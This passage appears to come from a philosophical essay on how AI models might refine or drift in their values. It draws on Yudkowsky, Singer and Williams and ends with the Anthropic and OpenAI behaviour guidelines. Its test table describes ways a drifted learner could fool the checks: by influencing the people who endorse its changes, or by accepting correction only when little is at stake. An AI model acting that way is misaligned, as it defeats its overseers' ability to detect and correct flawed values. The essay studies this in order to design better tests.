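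She also can't settle the matter by asking which procedure her ideal self would choose, because she needs a procedure to find out who her ideal self is. She could use the one she now prefers, but that preference might be mistaken, and she may be as undecided about procedures as she is about everything else. Checking whether she approves of the procedure afterwards is too easy a test, because a bad procedure could also lead her to approve of it, just as a man who joins a cult at a weekend retreat will probably say that the retreat helped him see the truth.

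The choice of procedure would hardly matter if most reasonable procedures led to the same values. Yudkowsky allows for this, but he also accepts that different starting designs might lead to different stable results, and that the programmers have to choose one. He thinks a single unifying moral theory is unlikely to exist. He seems fairly relaxed about the programmers' influence, provided that they act fairly and the result is a good place to live. People whose values survive under one design but not another would find this hard to accept.

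Yudkowsky considers a safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. But a good outcome might horrify the judge. Many Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by interracial marriage, and Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. People need a veto to stop a process that has gone wrong, but they may also use it to block a change that their descendants would be grateful for.

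### Testing the removal of partiality

Several tests could help to distinguish refinement from drift, although a learner whose values have drifted could pass any one of them.

| Test | Sign of drift | How a drifted learner could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | The people it learned from reject the change when someone explains it to them | It has already influenced what they want |
| Independence from order | Copies that meet the same arguments in different orders end up with different values | Every copy has the same bias towards simple principles |
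| Fit to unused judgements | It predicts human judgements kept out of its training less well than before | The old and new values agree about all the cases tested |
| Reversibility | New evidence from people cannot restore the old value | It accepts correction only while the change makes little difference |

Most participants in Everett and colleagues' experiments sided with the relative over the strangers, but they were judging particular cases, so the results don't show what people would think after hearing the arguments. To test fairly whether people would endorse a model that no longer distinguishes between a stranger and the agent's daughter, we would need to give parents both Singer's argument and Williams's reply, then show them the advice the changed model would give. Most parents would probably reject the change in a model that advises them about their own children, but they might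 well welcome it in one that allocates hospital beds.

It is easier to test the effect of order on a learner than on people, because a developer can make copies. Suppose twenty copies read the same arguments. Ten read Singer's pond argument first, and nine of them drop partiality. The other ten first read Williams's case of the man who can save his wife, and only three drop it. The order must then explain much of the change, and the developer could not claim that reflection required dropping partiality. If all twenty dropped it, that would be better evidence, but not conclusive, because much of the agreement in Freivogel's simulations came from a shared preference for simple theories.

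McManus and colleagues' ratings can serve as unused judgements. When a relative and a stranger both needed help, participants preferred the person who helped the relative in everyday settings, but the person who helped the stranger in jobs that require impartiality. A model without partiality would wrongly predict no difference in either setting, while a model that took account of the person's role could predict both preferences.

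The unused judgements have to include cases that separate the old value from its replacement. A model might still advise parents to put their own children first, but only because children usually do best when their parents look after them. Its advice would then match people's judgements about almost every ordinary family, and would differ only when a parent could do slightly more good for someone else's child and the loss of loyalty itself would harm nobody.

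A poor fit doesn't prove drift either. A learner that had correctly rejected slavery in 1800 would have predicted many people's judgements badly. The test shows that values have changed, but judging whether they have improved must depend partly on endorsement.

Whether the change is reversible depends on how the developer made it. If the model still records who is related to whom but has learned to give relatives no extra weight, new judgements from parents can raise that weight again. If the developer removed relationships from the outcome descriptions, the model cannot distinguish saving a daughter from saving a stranger, and new evidence will not help until the developer restores the missing information. Yudkowsky argues that a starting design should avoid steps that people cannot later undo.

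On this evidence, removing partiality from a model that advises parents would probably be drift. Letting a model that allocates hospital beds favour the doctors' relatives would also be drift.

### What two developers ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. It replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. Anthropic wants Claude to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, as in reflective equilibrium, instead of following one fixed moral framework. It also wants Claude to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing the reasoning seems. Claude may therefore reconsider its values in thought but should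 be conservative about acting on the result.

When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because its values may be flawed in ways that neither it nor Anthropic has noticed. This commitment to reversibility doesn't depend on anyone knowing which values are correct.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. A model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and it should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value. A mother who asks for help in putting her daughter first therefore seems entitled to it, unless this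 would harm someone else.

Both companies now rely more on reasons and less on separate rules, which pushes models towards systematic coherence. A model that understands why a rule exists can apply it sensibly in situations nobody foresaw. It can also decide that the rule no longer applies because the reason for it is absent, as Ngo's utilitarian does with honesty.
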